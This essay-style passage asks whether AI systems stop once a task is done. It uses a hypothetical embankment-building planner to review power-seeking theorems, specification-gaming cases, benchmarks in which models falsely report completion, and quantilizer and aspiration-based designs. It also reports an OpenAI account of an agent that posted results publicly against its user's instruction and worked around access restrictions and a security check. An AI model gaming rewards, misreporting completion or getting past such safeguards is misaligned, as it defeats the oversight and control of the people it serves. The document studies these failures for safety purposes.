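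Engineers already know how to build an ordinary embankment, so that task is closer to the cake with exact instructions. An emergency barrier on unfamiliar ground, with roads under water and the usual soil pit closed, is more like the open request. The council would then have more reason to let the machine improvise and less time to check the plan.

The number of available actions also affects whether a machine keeps going. Yudkowsky says his simple score might not be much of a problem if the robot could choose only between a full cauldron and an empty one. A TERMES robot can't buy a receiver, even if one would improve its chances of success, so the argument barely applies to it.

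However, designers may underestimate what a machine can do. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a simple search program to evolve an oscillating electronic circuit. Instead of using the capacitor, the program's design used the circuit tracks as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from the test equipment. The experiment shows that even a crude search can find options its designers never listed, although it is not an example of a machine working past its target. This risk is smaller for a machine that selects from a fixed menu than for one that can combine movements or write its own orders.

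### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Several researchers have tried to turn Omohundro's argument into mathematics. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known attempts and concludes that neither strongly supports fears of an AI catastrophe.

In an earlier model, published in 2015, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and give an agent a utility function for each one. The agent adds up the utilities and can move resources between regions. If it is indifferent to a region, it will take resources from there whenever they would increase its utility elsewhere, unless it has a better way of exploiting the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most *c*, the agent will still take the resources when the gain elsewhere is more than *c*.

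If a machine's goal gives no weight to a neighbour's field next to the embankment, the machine will dig up the field for even a tiny improvement in its chances of meeting the target, provided that digging carries no penalty. But because the goal is limited, so is the possible improvement. At a measured height of 3.35 m, the machine can gain at most about 0.0003 units, so a penalty of 0.001 for damaging the field would be enough to prevent this. A machine with an unlimited goal, such as making as many bricks as possible, could always find a gain large enough to outweigh a fixed penalty.

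Thorstad considers the theorem unsurprising because an agent with no concern for a region obviously won't treat it well. He points out that designers choose how much weight each region gets and could give a high weight to the one where people live. This is a good answer when the designers know what needs protecting. At the embankment, the council would probably remember the neighbour's field but might forget a badger sett or a buried cable.

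The other model, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021, does not assume a particular goal. It defines power as the average ability to achieve a range of possible goals. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can reach a copy of every future available from one position, plus others, by starting from a second position, then the second position gives at least as much power as the first for most ways of assigning rewards to states. "Most" refers to a count of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. The model usually represents being switched off as a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour staying on.

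Thorstad shows the weakness of this counting by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. There are more futures inside Dreamland than outside, so the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. The council could similarly give its machine a depot with a thousand parking bays and no way out, but it would be strange to expect this to solve the problem. If the extra bays don't change the machine's behaviour, the number of available states is not a good guide to that behaviour.

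People also don't choose a machine's goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the moral values of these acts were shuffled, helping would usually not be the best act, but that doesn't make a reasonably moral person likely to attack her. Similarly, the council would not pick an order at random from all the orders it could write.

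The calculation for the wall avoids this objection because it starts with one specified goal. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The calculation doesn't need to establish the third, because the town would have a problem even if its machine hoarded only a few thousand cubic metres of soil.

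Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent will do, and this distinction still applies to a machine building a wall. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A machine that had to consider its fuel bill, its next job and the neighbours could stop for similar reasons.

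Thorstad also complains that these models describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. A machine that can negotiate with soil suppliers can probably work out that the council doesn't want a 5 m bank. Soares answers that understanding what people want is not the same as having it as a goal. A program may use a detailed model of human wishes to predict its surroundings without those wishes changing its own score. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often real systems understand an intention and ignore it. Thorstad is right that anyone who claims a particular system has this gap between understanding and goals has to argue for it rather than assume it.

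He also suggests that simple fixes might work, such as multiplying an action's value by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. The council could use the probability that it would approve the plan. A modest plan with a 99.9% chance of success and a 95% chance of approval scores 0.949. A plan to build three banks with a 20% chance of approval scores less than 0.2, however reliable the banks are. The modest plan scores much higher, provided that the machine estimates approval honestly and that misleading the council isn't an easier way to get approval.

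Some of the concern remains even under weak assumptions about goals. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that if one assumes little about an AI's designers, only a few instrumental goals are still likely. One is leaving less of the future to chance, which the machine does when it adds another 10 cm.

### Which machines does the argument fit?

The argument applies to a machine that chooses actions by predicting their results, has a goal it can never be certain of achieving, and can take actions that carry no penalty. The machine must also still be running and free to act after it passes the completion test. Most existing machines fail at least one of these conditions.

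| Machine | How it chooses the next action | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roller with a fixed number of passes | Follows a list | No |
| TERMES robots | Compare the wall with a map | No, although they repair the wall indefinitely |
| Scheduling software at Naruse Dam | Searches for the best order of fixed tasks | Only to the search, since it cannot add tasks |
| Planner that uses the fewest blocks | Searches for the smallest workable structure | Hardly, because every block has a cost |
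| AI planner told to "make sure the bank is at least 3 m high", with a purchasing account | Predicts how each action affects the chance of success | Yes, if it maximises that chance and the costs are missing or very low |

The last machine in the table is hypothetical. It could be planning software, run from an office, that surveys the site, orders soil and sends task lists to ordinary driverless excavators. Each excavator would stop when it finished its list, but the software could then send it another.

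## Do trained AI systems stop when the task is done?

A planner that keeps sending excavators back to a finished bank is hypothetical, but researchers have given trained AI systems many other tasks with a clear end. Training automatically adjusts a program until it does well on examples or collects more reward. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, so an engineer may not find anything like the TERMES height test in the trained program.

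A trained system can keep working after its task is done because it fails to detect that the task is complete. It can also detect completion and continue because more work still brings some reward. In both cases the townspeople see a 3 m bank and a moving excavator, but a better sensor fixes only the failure to detect completion.

### A robot arm rewarded for height

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The team worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and then the simulation ended it. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm learned nothing, because its random early movements almost never stacked them. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for getting partway:

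- 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick;
- 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table;
- 1 for having the bricks stacked.

The reward for height was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the designers wanted. They wanted a grasp, and assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While they were designing the rewards, however, one version measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick raises that face without any need to stack it. (The accounts differ slightly. Popov and colleagues call this a grasping reward, while Krakovna and colleagues say the arm received it when it was not touching the brick.)

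Another of the arm's failures is closer to the problem of stopping. The arm held the brick and didn't stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it started to receive the stacking reward. Suppose that 100 steps remain, the arm receives its reward at every step, and stacking takes 20 steps during which it gets nothing. Holding the brick throughout yields 100 × 0.25 = 25, while stacking it successfully yields 80 × 1 = 80. If a failed attempt yields nothing, stacking is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 31% of the time, which is unlikely early in training.

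Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that steered a boat in the computer game *Coast Runners*. It was supposed to complete a race but also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the route, so it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished. A machine rewarded for each load of soil it places could likewise keep digging soil out of the bank and putting it back. Better detection of the finish would not solve either problem, because finishing would end the rewards.

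A more complete specification can close these gaps if the designers think of every condition. For the bricks, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Designers can avoid writing the conditions down by asking people to judge the result, but human judgment is also a proxy. In one experiment, a simulated hand learned to appear to grasp an object by hovering between it and the camera. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

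Height alone would also be a poor proxy for whether the town's embankment is finished. The old crest is 3 m wide, so the machine could heap a sharp ridge on it, 3 m wide at the base and 1 m high, using about 300 m³ of soil instead of 2,600 m³. The lowest reading along the crest would then be 3.00 m, and the machine would stop far too early, leaving a ridge that a flood could easily cut through.

Popov and colleagues trained the arm to stack the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials from random starting positions. When they started training attempts at points along successful runs, the arm was close enough to the goal to learn from the reward for stacked bricks, without intermediate rewards. The simulation still ended every attempt, so even the successful arm never had to determine that it was finished.

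### How robots with learned control signal completion

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models don't necessarily produce a signal that means "finished". *ReViP* (2026) treats a robot as having declared completion when its actions stop changing much, and notes that the model doesn't decide this directly. A "false completion" is such a declaration made when the camera images show that the goal is unmet.

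*ReViP* links false completion to an imbalance between vision and proprioception, the robot's information about its own body position. An excavator with this fault might perform the emptying motion correctly and treat the load as delivered, even though wet clay was still stuck in the bucket.

Several designs add an explicit completion test. *SeqVLA* (2025) adds a small classifier to an existing model called π₀. The classifier uses the same internal features that the model uses to choose movements, and estimates the probability that the current part of the task is complete. During training, the total error is

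*L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>action</sub> + *λL*<sub>completion</sub>,

where *λ* sets how much mistakes about completion count relative to mistakes in movement. Someone still has to choose how high the probability must be before the robot moves on. A low threshold makes it stop early more often, and a high one makes it continue for longer.

The method in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (2026) compares the current camera image with stored images of past successes. It calculates the correlation *r* between the brightness values of the pixels in two images and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

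*S* = (*r* + 1)/2.

The robot stops when *S* exceeds a preset threshold. This measure tolerates uniform changes in brightness and contrast, which is useful on a factory bench. But most of a photograph of the embankment would show sky, grass and river, so a 2.9 m bank would score almost the same as a 3 m bank. A moving shadow could change the score more than the last load of soil. The method also needs images of earlier successes, which the town doesn't have because it is building this bank only once.

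A separate program can check the work instead. In *VLA^2* (2025), a verifier receives video of each subtask and answers a yes-or-no question about it. For a "place" instruction, the question includes whether the gripper has moved away, so an object still in the robot's grip shouldn't pass. But it also covers whether the named object "or anything else" is in position. This may help when the verifier doesn't recognise the object, but the robot could pass with the wrong one. A similar test for the embankment might pass because it counted a truck parked on the crest as part of the structure.

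In *WorldGuide* (2026), the planner outputs either the next action or a marker that ends the task, and another part of the system generates video of what each action would do. When the planner used these generated images, 91.75% of its plans would have achieved the goal if carried out correctly, compared with 86.41% without them. A score for repeated or skipped steps, where lower is better, fell from 20.19 to 15.73.

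These figures measure plans, not completed physical work. The score also counts repeated and skipped steps together, so it doesn't show whether the planner usually stopped too late or too early. Still, the improvement suggests that a list of past instructions is a poor record of progress. The town's planner would similarly misjudge its progress if it counted every truckload of soil it had ordered as already on the bank.

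### How often do models stop too early or too late?

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored whether a model completed a task separately from whether it reported completion. They tested 20 multimodal (text-and-image) models on 1,000 household tasks in simulated houses, including general models and some tuned for robot tasks, such as MiMo-Embodied-7B. The models acted by selecting skills such as walking, clicking on an object and reporting. Their only view of the house came from a first-person camera, and they received no signal that an action had worked.

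Each model had to end a task with a report, such as "success", or "on" for a lamp. A program then compared the report with the true state of the simulation. Tasks had limits of 5 to 40 steps, and a model that reached the limit without reporting failed, even if it had done what the instruction required. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed and correctly reported | Most common reporting error, as a share of all tasks |
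|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report, 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report, 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report, 54.0% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | 21.3% | No report, 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report, 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | No report, 44.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |

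The clearest figures for stopping too late show how often a model completed a task but then used up its remaining steps without reporting completion. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 tasks it completed (about 50%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 577 (about 0.7%). InternVL3.5-38B completed almost as many tasks as Doubao-Seed-1.8, but correctly reported completion in fewer than half as many.

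InternVL3.5-38B mostly continued to move around the house after completing a task. This looks like a failure to detect completion rather than an attempt to achieve more, because once a lamp is on, there is nothing more to achieve. When models correctly reported that a task was complete, they did so within one or two steps on average. If they didn't report it quickly, they rarely reported it at all.

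Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no progress toward the goal. The model may have misjudged the scene or reported success as a default way to end the task, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Some false reports were wrong answers to questions such as whether a lamp was on, so the rates in the table don't measure early stopping alone.

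Chen and colleagues also tried signaling to the models when an object was too far away to use or something was blocking the path. With these signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of correctly reported completions rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the rate at which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of correctly reported completions rose by only 0.9 points. InternVL3.5-38B ran into blocked paths less often but failed to report about as often as before.

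Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete, so the experiment doesn't rule out a simple fix such as connecting the model to a height sensor. It suggests that making a machine better at moving soil won't necessarily make it better at recognising a finished bank. The results come from one simulator where reports were compulsory, and Chen and colleagues have not shown that the findings apply to physical robots. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest rate of false reports in the table, was already a year old when the paper appeared.

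Even a low error rate causes trouble when a machine checks its work many times. At 10 m³ a load, the town's order takes 260 loads. Suppose the machine checks the bank after each load, and each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing an unfinished bank. The chance that it stops early is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 93%.

By comparison, a check that misses a finished bank half the time adds only one extra load on average. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce the chance of an early stop to about 2.5%, if the checks aren't both wrong for the same reason, such as a dirty lens.

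### Holding a quantity at a target

The household tasks provide little evidence about whether a model would keep increasing something past its target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running ten trials of 100 steps for each model on each task. In the simplest task, the model had to keep an agent's internal level near a target. At each step, the model saw the current level and the full history, then chose how many potatoes the agent should eat. Eating raised the level, and random changes moved it up or down. If the level was too high, the model had to choose zero and wait.

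Both models were mostly successful with one level. They had much more trouble with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Three of GPT-4o mini's trials show what happened:

| Trial | How the second level rose | Final amount above the target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The model waited while the level was too high, then started adding to it again at step 67 | 131 |
| 4 | Both levels stayed near their targets for about 40 steps, then the model kept adding to the second | 227 |
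| 6 | From step 31 the model usually added more each time, reaching 325 units in one step | 10,978 |

The first level ended within 6 units of its target in all three trials. If the town's machine had to keep the bank at 3 m and a soil reserve at 500 m³, a similar failure could leave the reserve at the right size while the bank kept growing.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report an overall failure rate. The labels on their annotated examples suggest that at least half of GPT-4o mini's ten trials with two levels contained some failure, though not necessarily one as extreme as these. Some trials in the study succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually didn't recover once they started to fail. They argue that averages would hide the pattern because failures began at different steps and affected different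 levels. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a failure count would still show how common the problem was.

In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two stores, and each additional unit in a store brought a smaller reward than the last. The best strategy was to keep the stores balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to put everything into the first store and ended with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. The models did better when the instructions explicitly recommended balance, but GPT-4o mini still ended one such trial with 125 units in one store and 1,105 in the other.

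When the models had to harvest a crop that regrew, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overharvest, but GPT-4o mini often took too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini cycled between harvests of two, three and four units even when the crop had reached its maximum of 20. This underharvesting is hard to explain as a general drive to take more.

The runaway trials also don't fit the theoretical argument for continuing, which says that a machine keeps working because each extra action slightly raises its score. In *BioBlue*, overshooting the target lowered the reward, so a competent maximiser would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible explanations, including that training leaves models with a tendency to maximise when uncertain, and that the models increasingly copied their own earlier actions. In trial 6, a run of additions began 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, which looks a lot like a model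 continuing a number sequence. The models didn't need the history to do the task, so repeating the trials without it would help test the copying explanation.

The instructions may also have contributed. The models were told to "optimise for the best rewards" and that rewards depended partly on the action taken, which could have implied that eating was good in itself. But the models rarely failed on one level with the same wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the results.

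Pihlakas first compared the models to a "utility monster", a philosopher's term for a being that gets more benefit from resources than anyone else. After a reader objected to this use of the term, he changed it to "runaway optimiser". The new label still implies that the models were optimising something, which the results don't establish.

Vending-Bench, a related experiment by Backlund and Petersson that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, supports the narrower claim that long tasks can go wrong after a good start. Language models ran a simulated vending machine, and every model had some runs that derailed. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up. They included forgotten orders and misunderstood delivery schedules as well as excessive buying.

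Both *BioBlue* models are old by 2026 standards, and ten trials per task is a small sample. The experiments are therefore less useful for predicting how a current model would behave than for showing why a machine should be tested over a full-length job, since an excavator that works correctly for its first day might still go wrong on the twelfth.

### Software agents that exceeded their assignment

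*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI had given a limited group of its staff monitored access to the model. Earlier OpenAI models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits on its work.

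In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only in the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, got past a restriction meant to prevent outside access.

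In this case, the model had two sets of instructions, and one included a step after the point where its user wanted it to stop. That conflict explains the case better than a desire for endless improvement does. The town could create the same conflict by giving its planner both the 3 m order and the US freeboard rule. If the rule required 3.21 m, a planner that followed it would add about 650 m³ of soil that the council hadn't ordered.

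OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. Software actions can therefore be as hard to reverse as earthwork, even when the original file is easy to delete.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions to its problem, although those solutions were private. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. Its comments to the user openly described what it was doing, so it had recognised the restriction and continued anyway. This is closer to the behaviour that the theoretical argument predicts, though it doesn't show that the model was maximising a probability of success.

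OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within their instructions for longer. A machine can therefore exceed its order because it has forgotten the order's limits, even if it can tell when the task is done and has no reason to continue. On the embankment, a planner might remember the 3 m target but forget that a neighbouring field was off limits.

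After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, changed its training and added monitoring before restoring limited access. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began exploring others, including some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI published its account in July, several weeks after restoring access, and had seen no serious circumvention in that time.

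The post is useful because it describes real work rather than a test designed to provoke this behaviour. But OpenAI was assessing its own model, and it doesn't report how many sessions it reviewed or what share of them involved unwanted actions. The examples show that a capable agent can exceed its assignment, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

### Would an earth-moving machine behave the same way?

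These findings apply most directly to planning software that orders soil and assigns work to excavators. Such software could use the same kind of language model as OpenAI's agent and have similar access to messages, files and purchasing accounts. It could receive conflicting instructions or lose track of an instruction during a long job. The findings apply much less to a roller that can only drive a fixed number of passes, because it cannot order more soil or look for a way around a restriction.

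An embankment is easier to check than many household tasks because a receiver can measure its height directly and ordinary code can compare the reading with 3.00 m. As long as the reading is accurate, the machine doesn't need a language model to judge whether the bank looks finished. The household results are therefore more relevant to a machine that judges the bank by camera.

Earthwork is also slow. OpenAI's agent needed about an hour to get past a restriction and publish its results. In the same time, an excavator that places 200 m³ in a ten-hour day adds only 20 m³, which raises the finished bank by less than 1 cm. If nobody notices for a week, it adds 1,400 m³ and raises the bank by about 44 cm.

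## Which goals would make the machine stop by itself?

An excavator that keeps adding soil to a finished bank does little harm if somebody notices within a day. A better goal would give it no reason to add the soil, even when nobody is watching. The proposals below penalize the machine for what it uses or changes, limit the plans it can choose from, or keep it unsure enough about what the council wants that it asks.

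### Prices and a deadline

A penalty on height stops the machine from raising the bank indefinitely, but it doesn't limit surveys, guards or stockpiles. The council can also give the machine credit only for the height that a surveyor measures on a fixed date, such as 1 October. After that date, further work can't raise the machine's score, so even a tiny penalty for running the engine makes switching off the best choice. Without that penalty, switching off and carrying on score the same, and the machine might do either.

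The survey date is hard to choose because fresh fill settles. If the survey takes place the day after the last load, loose soil scores as high as compacted soil. A survey a year later rewards the machine for compacting the soil properly, but also for guarding the bank and keeping spare soil for that whole year.

Before the deadline, a penalty for running time would discourage surveys, fences and patrols, since they all take time. But ordering 1,000 m³ of soil takes only a second, so the council would also need a penalty for spending. Neither penalty would discourage the machine from damaging a neighbour's field if digging there is quick and costs nothing.

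*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a stricter kind of deadline called myopic training, which never adjusts a system in response to results beyond a short time horizon. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with an overseer's approval as feedback, avoided some forms of reward hacking, where a system collects reward without doing the intended task. A planner trained only on each day's results wouldn't learn to build a stockpile that becomes useful a month later. The overseer would have to do the long-range thinking, such as checking that there is enough soil to finish.

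Capping the total score, which looks like a simpler way to discourage gaming, did not prevent it in one simulated test. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a cap on an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a reward for finishing, plus at most 0.75 for relieving three artificial "needs", such as a need to pick something up. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly, the trained agent solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

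On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, finishing could score more than the cap, and the best strategy found was to reset the needs once or twice and still finish. The learning algorithm didn't learn to do this. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, it solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, it failed in 17 of 20 runs. So a machine can abandon the bank even when its best strategy is to finish it, if it has an easy way to satisfy part of its score, such as resetting its own height gauge.

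### Picking from plans that people would make

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising expected utility. It needs a trusted distribution *D*, such as the plans that human contractors would draw up, weighted by how likely they are to draw up each one. The machine ranks these plans by how well they meet its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1, it imitates the contractors. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-ranked plan that a contractor might have made.

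The limit on harm comes from the random choice. If contractors produce plan *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer picks it with probability *Q*(*a*), which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, because the machine spreads its choice over a fraction *q* of the distribution. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm from plan *a* that the machine's goal fails to count, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

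Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from an ordinary contractor's plan. With *q* = 0.1, the machine's expected harm is therefore at most ten times the contractor's.

Suppose the council has 100 contractors' plans, all equally likely. One takes soil from the neighbour's field and does 500,000 euros of damage, and the other 99 do none, so the average is 5,000 euros. The 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the ten plans most likely to succeed. If the harmful plan is among them, the expected damage is 50,000 euros, which is the limit. A maximiser would choose the harmful plan if it ranked first, and do 500,000 euros of damage.

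The contractors' habits also limit the height. If their planned heights follow a bell curve centred on 3.15 m with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and higher banks rank better, the top tenth of plans averages about 3.33 m and the top hundredth about 3.42 m. More importantly for stopping, every contractor's plan ends with the crew going home, so a quantilizer that picks a whole plan and follows it will also stop.

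This also helps with a weakness of plain satisficing, under which handing the job to a maximiser can count as good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that if contractors rarely would. But contractors often subcontract, and this protection weakens if they start subcontracting to firms that use open-ended planning software.

#### When the trusted plans are poor

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the distribution is based on local contractors and a fifth of them dump waste in the river, the limit on expected harm is a multiple of a harm that is already large.

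The same inequality also limits the chance of picking a good plan. In an emergency with the roads under water, perhaps one in 1,000 contractors' plans would work, so a 0.1-quantilizer would have at most a 1% chance of picking a working plan.

Hidden benefits weaken the bound too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers plans whose uncounted effects can be good as well as bad. If the average uncounted loss is at most *k* and no plan has an uncounted benefit above *c*, the quantilizer's expected loss is at most

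*k*/*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*.

Suppose some contractors repair the footpath without being asked, a benefit of up to 20,000 euros, and the average loss after counting this benefit is 5,000 euros. At *q* = 0.1 the limit rises from 50,000 to 230,000 euros, because the benefits of helpful plans can offset the losses from harmful ones in the average. If uncounted benefits and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that it is realistic to assume this for a fully general autonomous task, but that the original bound might suit some narrower tasks. Raising a bank to a fixed height is probably one of these.

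A developer might train a model to imitate contractors instead of collecting their plans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that such a model can be a weak limit, because it may give some probability to unfamiliar actions that people would never take. If the model gives a 1% chance to cutting through a buried cable, a 0.1-quantilizer based on it can choose that action up to 10% of the time, even if a quantilizer based on the real contractors' actions would never choose it.

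#### When the choice is repeated

The bound applies to only one choice. Suppose the machine quantilizes again every morning, and the bank collapses if somebody digs soil from its foot on three mornings in a row. If a contractor digs there on 5% of mornings, independently, the probability of digging on three given mornings is 1 in 8,000. A 0.1-quantilizer may dig there on up to half of all mornings, which raises the probability to as much as 1 in 8. This is 1,000 times the contractor's risk, compared with at most ten times for a single choice.

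*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for repeated choices, but it assumes that costs are independent, and this collapse violates that assumption. Quantilizing a complete plan once keeps the tenfold limit, but the plan must already include what to do after a flood or a breakdown, and contractors seldom write all of that down.

#### How strict should *q* be?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which a flawed score favours a rare bad option. Two ordinary options each have a probability of 49%. Their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.62 and 0.48. The third option has a probability of 2%, a quality of only 0.4 and the highest score, 0.64. Applying a quantilizer to these figures gives:

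| *q* | Chance of the bad option | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

More selection improves the result up to a point and then ruins it, but the council couldn't find the best *q* without knowing the true quality. A similar problem affects best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model drafts *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This method can make any given answer at most *n* times as likely as before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several possible effects of stronger selection, including one in which true quality improves and then declines.

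Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but it was rewarded for being far to the right. An ordinary learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish. The quantilizers beat the ordinary agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee.

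Recent assessments are also lukewarm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. In tests reported in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), methods that keep a system close to a trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) often couldn't both prevent reward hacking and reach the best policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward. If the town's receiver is stuck at 2.90 m, for example, the machine will rank the contractors' plans wrongly at any *q*.

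### Aiming at a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that aim for an acceptable range instead of the highest possible score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) calls this range an aspiration. An aspiration can cover several quantities at once, such as height gained and soil used, and the agent has no reason to push any of them beyond the range.

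The agent needs a model that predicts the possible results of each action. With one quantity, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach, both from the current state and after each possible action.
2. It picks a candidate action freely. If the target range doesn't fit within what is reachable after that action, it shifts the range and, where necessary, shrinks it.
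3. If the shift was upward, it finds a second action with a downward shift, or the reverse. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original range.
4. It acts, observes the result and passes a new target on to the next step.

For step 3, suppose the bank needs 5 cm more on the last day, but the machine can only add a 20 cm layer or nothing. It adds the layer with a probability of one quarter. The average height added is exactly 5 cm, but the bank ends up 5 cm too low three times out of four and 15 cm too high the rest of the time.

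Step 4 can also leave errors in place. Suppose the machine still has to add 38 to 42 cm, and it places 20 cm today. There is an even chance that rain washes 10 cm away, so today's expected gain is 15 cm. Over the next three days it can add anything from 0 to 60 cm, with no more rain, which makes the reachable total 15 to 75 cm. The centre of the target, 40 cm, lies a fraction

(40 − 15)/(75 − 15) = 5/12

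of the way along that range. The rule that Dima and colleagues work out keeps this fraction the same in the next state, where 5/12 of 60 cm is 25 cm. (Dumas had used a similar fraction in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (2023).) The new target is therefore 23 to 27 cm whether or not it rains. After a dry day the bank is heading for a gain of 45 cm, and after a wet one for 35 cm.

The council would presumably prefer a machine that responded to the rain. The general method allows this, because a target of 20 cm after a dry day and 30 cm after a wet one gives the same average. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce the variation in the total. They also show how to set targets for probabilities. The council could require at least a 95% chance that the final height is between 3.00 and 3.10 m, and at most a 1% chance that the machine uses more than 3,000 m³ of soil, if some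 plan can meet both conditions.

An aspiration gives the machine no reason to add a fourth metre of height, but it doesn't make the machine switch off. Dima and colleagues assume a finite task in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, so their task always ends. On a real site, a machine with no more height to add could keep surveying or driving around while staying within its target range. The council could set ranges for running time and spending, but it would again have to think of each quantity first.

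Dima and colleagues suggest using generic safety criteria to choose among the many acceptable actions. One is "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned. A machine that controls a full soil depot and ten trucks has more disordering potential than one parked with an empty tank. They propose using such a measure to make some actions less likely rather than minimising it outright, which would bring back the problem of extreme optimisation.

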